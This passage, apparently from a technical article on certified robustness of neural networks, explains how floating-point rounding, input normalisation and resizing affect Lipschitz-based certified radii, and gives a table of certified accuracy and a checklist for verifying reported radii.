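Murray's certifier uses the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. For the predicted class y and every rival j, it requires

f_y(x) − f_j(x) − K_yj·ε − (E₀ + E_ε) > 0.

E₀ bounds how much rounding can change the logit gap at the input itself, and E_ε bounds that change at every input within distance ε. Suppose the gap is 0.50, the pairwise constant is 1.5 and ε is 0.3. The ordinary check requires a gap of 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the input passes with 0.05 to spare. It still passes if E₀ and E_ε are both 0.01, but not if both are 0.03, because they then add up to 0.06.

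The certifier computes these allowances layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, then adds new error in proportion to the size of the values it handles. The certifier also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can store. It runs Gram iteration in float64, the more precise 64-bit format, and adds the possible rounding error to the result. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms to 19.5 seconds.

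Before deployment, a developer can also run the network in float64 and measure the rounding error and the size of the values at each input. These measurements replace some worst-case assumptions, which makes the allowances smaller. The table gives certified accuracy for networks running in float32. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Test set and radius | No rounding allowance | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
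|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST-ByClass, 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced, 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses far more than the others. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, whereas K·ε grows with the radius, and a typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the test radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST-ByClass. Network size does not explain the difference, because the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same architecture and loses less than one point.

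Each input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also tested GPUPoly, a verifier that tracks the possible range of each neuron's value instead of a Lipschitz constant. It verified 41.3% of the CIFAR-10 images without a rounding allowance, against a smaller set of perturbations, but only 3.0% with a partial allowance for float32.

The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. For networks that run in float64, the allowance did not reduce certified accuracy, but in float16 the certifier could not certify any input. Murray proved the theory with a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program without such a proof. It also handles only fully connected ReLU networks, not the large convolutional and residual networks with the highest certified accuracies.

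LipNeXt's training procedure uses reduced precision to reduce the computation needed to keep the weight matrices orthogonal. Brau and colleagues point out that its Lipschitz constant of one therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They report no false certificates, but tiny deviations from orthogonality could add up in a deep network. If each of 100 matrices had a norm of 1.001, the product of the norms would be 1.105 and the radii would be about 10% too long. Computing upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices would reveal such an error.

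### Input scaling

An error in the units can be much larger than any of these numerical errors. Image programs often subtract the mean from every pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before passing the image to the network. Subtraction does not affect distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes them four times as large. The division is a linear layer with norm 4, so it multiplies K by 4.

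Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has a logit margin of 0.57 at some image. The certified radius is 0.40 in normalised units, but only 0.10 in the original pixel units. The usual test radius of 0.141 applies to pixel values from 0 to 1, so the image fails the test, and comparing 0.40 with 0.141 would wrongly count it as certified. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the conversion factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues similarly bound the Lipschitz constant of a batch normalization layer by its largest scaling factor.

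Resizing can also change K. If a program doubles an image's width and height by repeating every pixel, a change to one pixel value is copied to four pixels. This doubles the Euclidean length of the change, and therefore doubles K.

A radius in normalised units, such as Murray's radius of 0.1 for HIGGS, is valid if the units are clear. This radius allows a change of up to 5 in the original units for a feature with a standard deviation of 50, and up to 0.2 for one with a standard deviation of 2.

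### How to check a reported radius

A sensible order is to begin with the mistakes that can distort the radius most and are easiest to find.

1. Check the units of the radius and how it measures distance. K must include every step from the original input to the logits, including normalization and resizing.
2. Check that the formula fits the constant. A bound for the whole logit vector needs the factor √2, while a pairwise constant does not.
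3. Recompute the layer norms from the final weights, using a method that bounds them from above.
4. Attack the certified inputs. A single changed label within the radius proves that a certificate is false. A failed attack proves little, because a loose bound can hide an overstated radius.
5. Find out which number format the network runs in and who supplied the weights. Float16 or untrusted weights call for an explicit rounding allowance.
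6. Once the radius has passed these checks, compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack. The difference is the most that a tighter bound could add without retraining the network.
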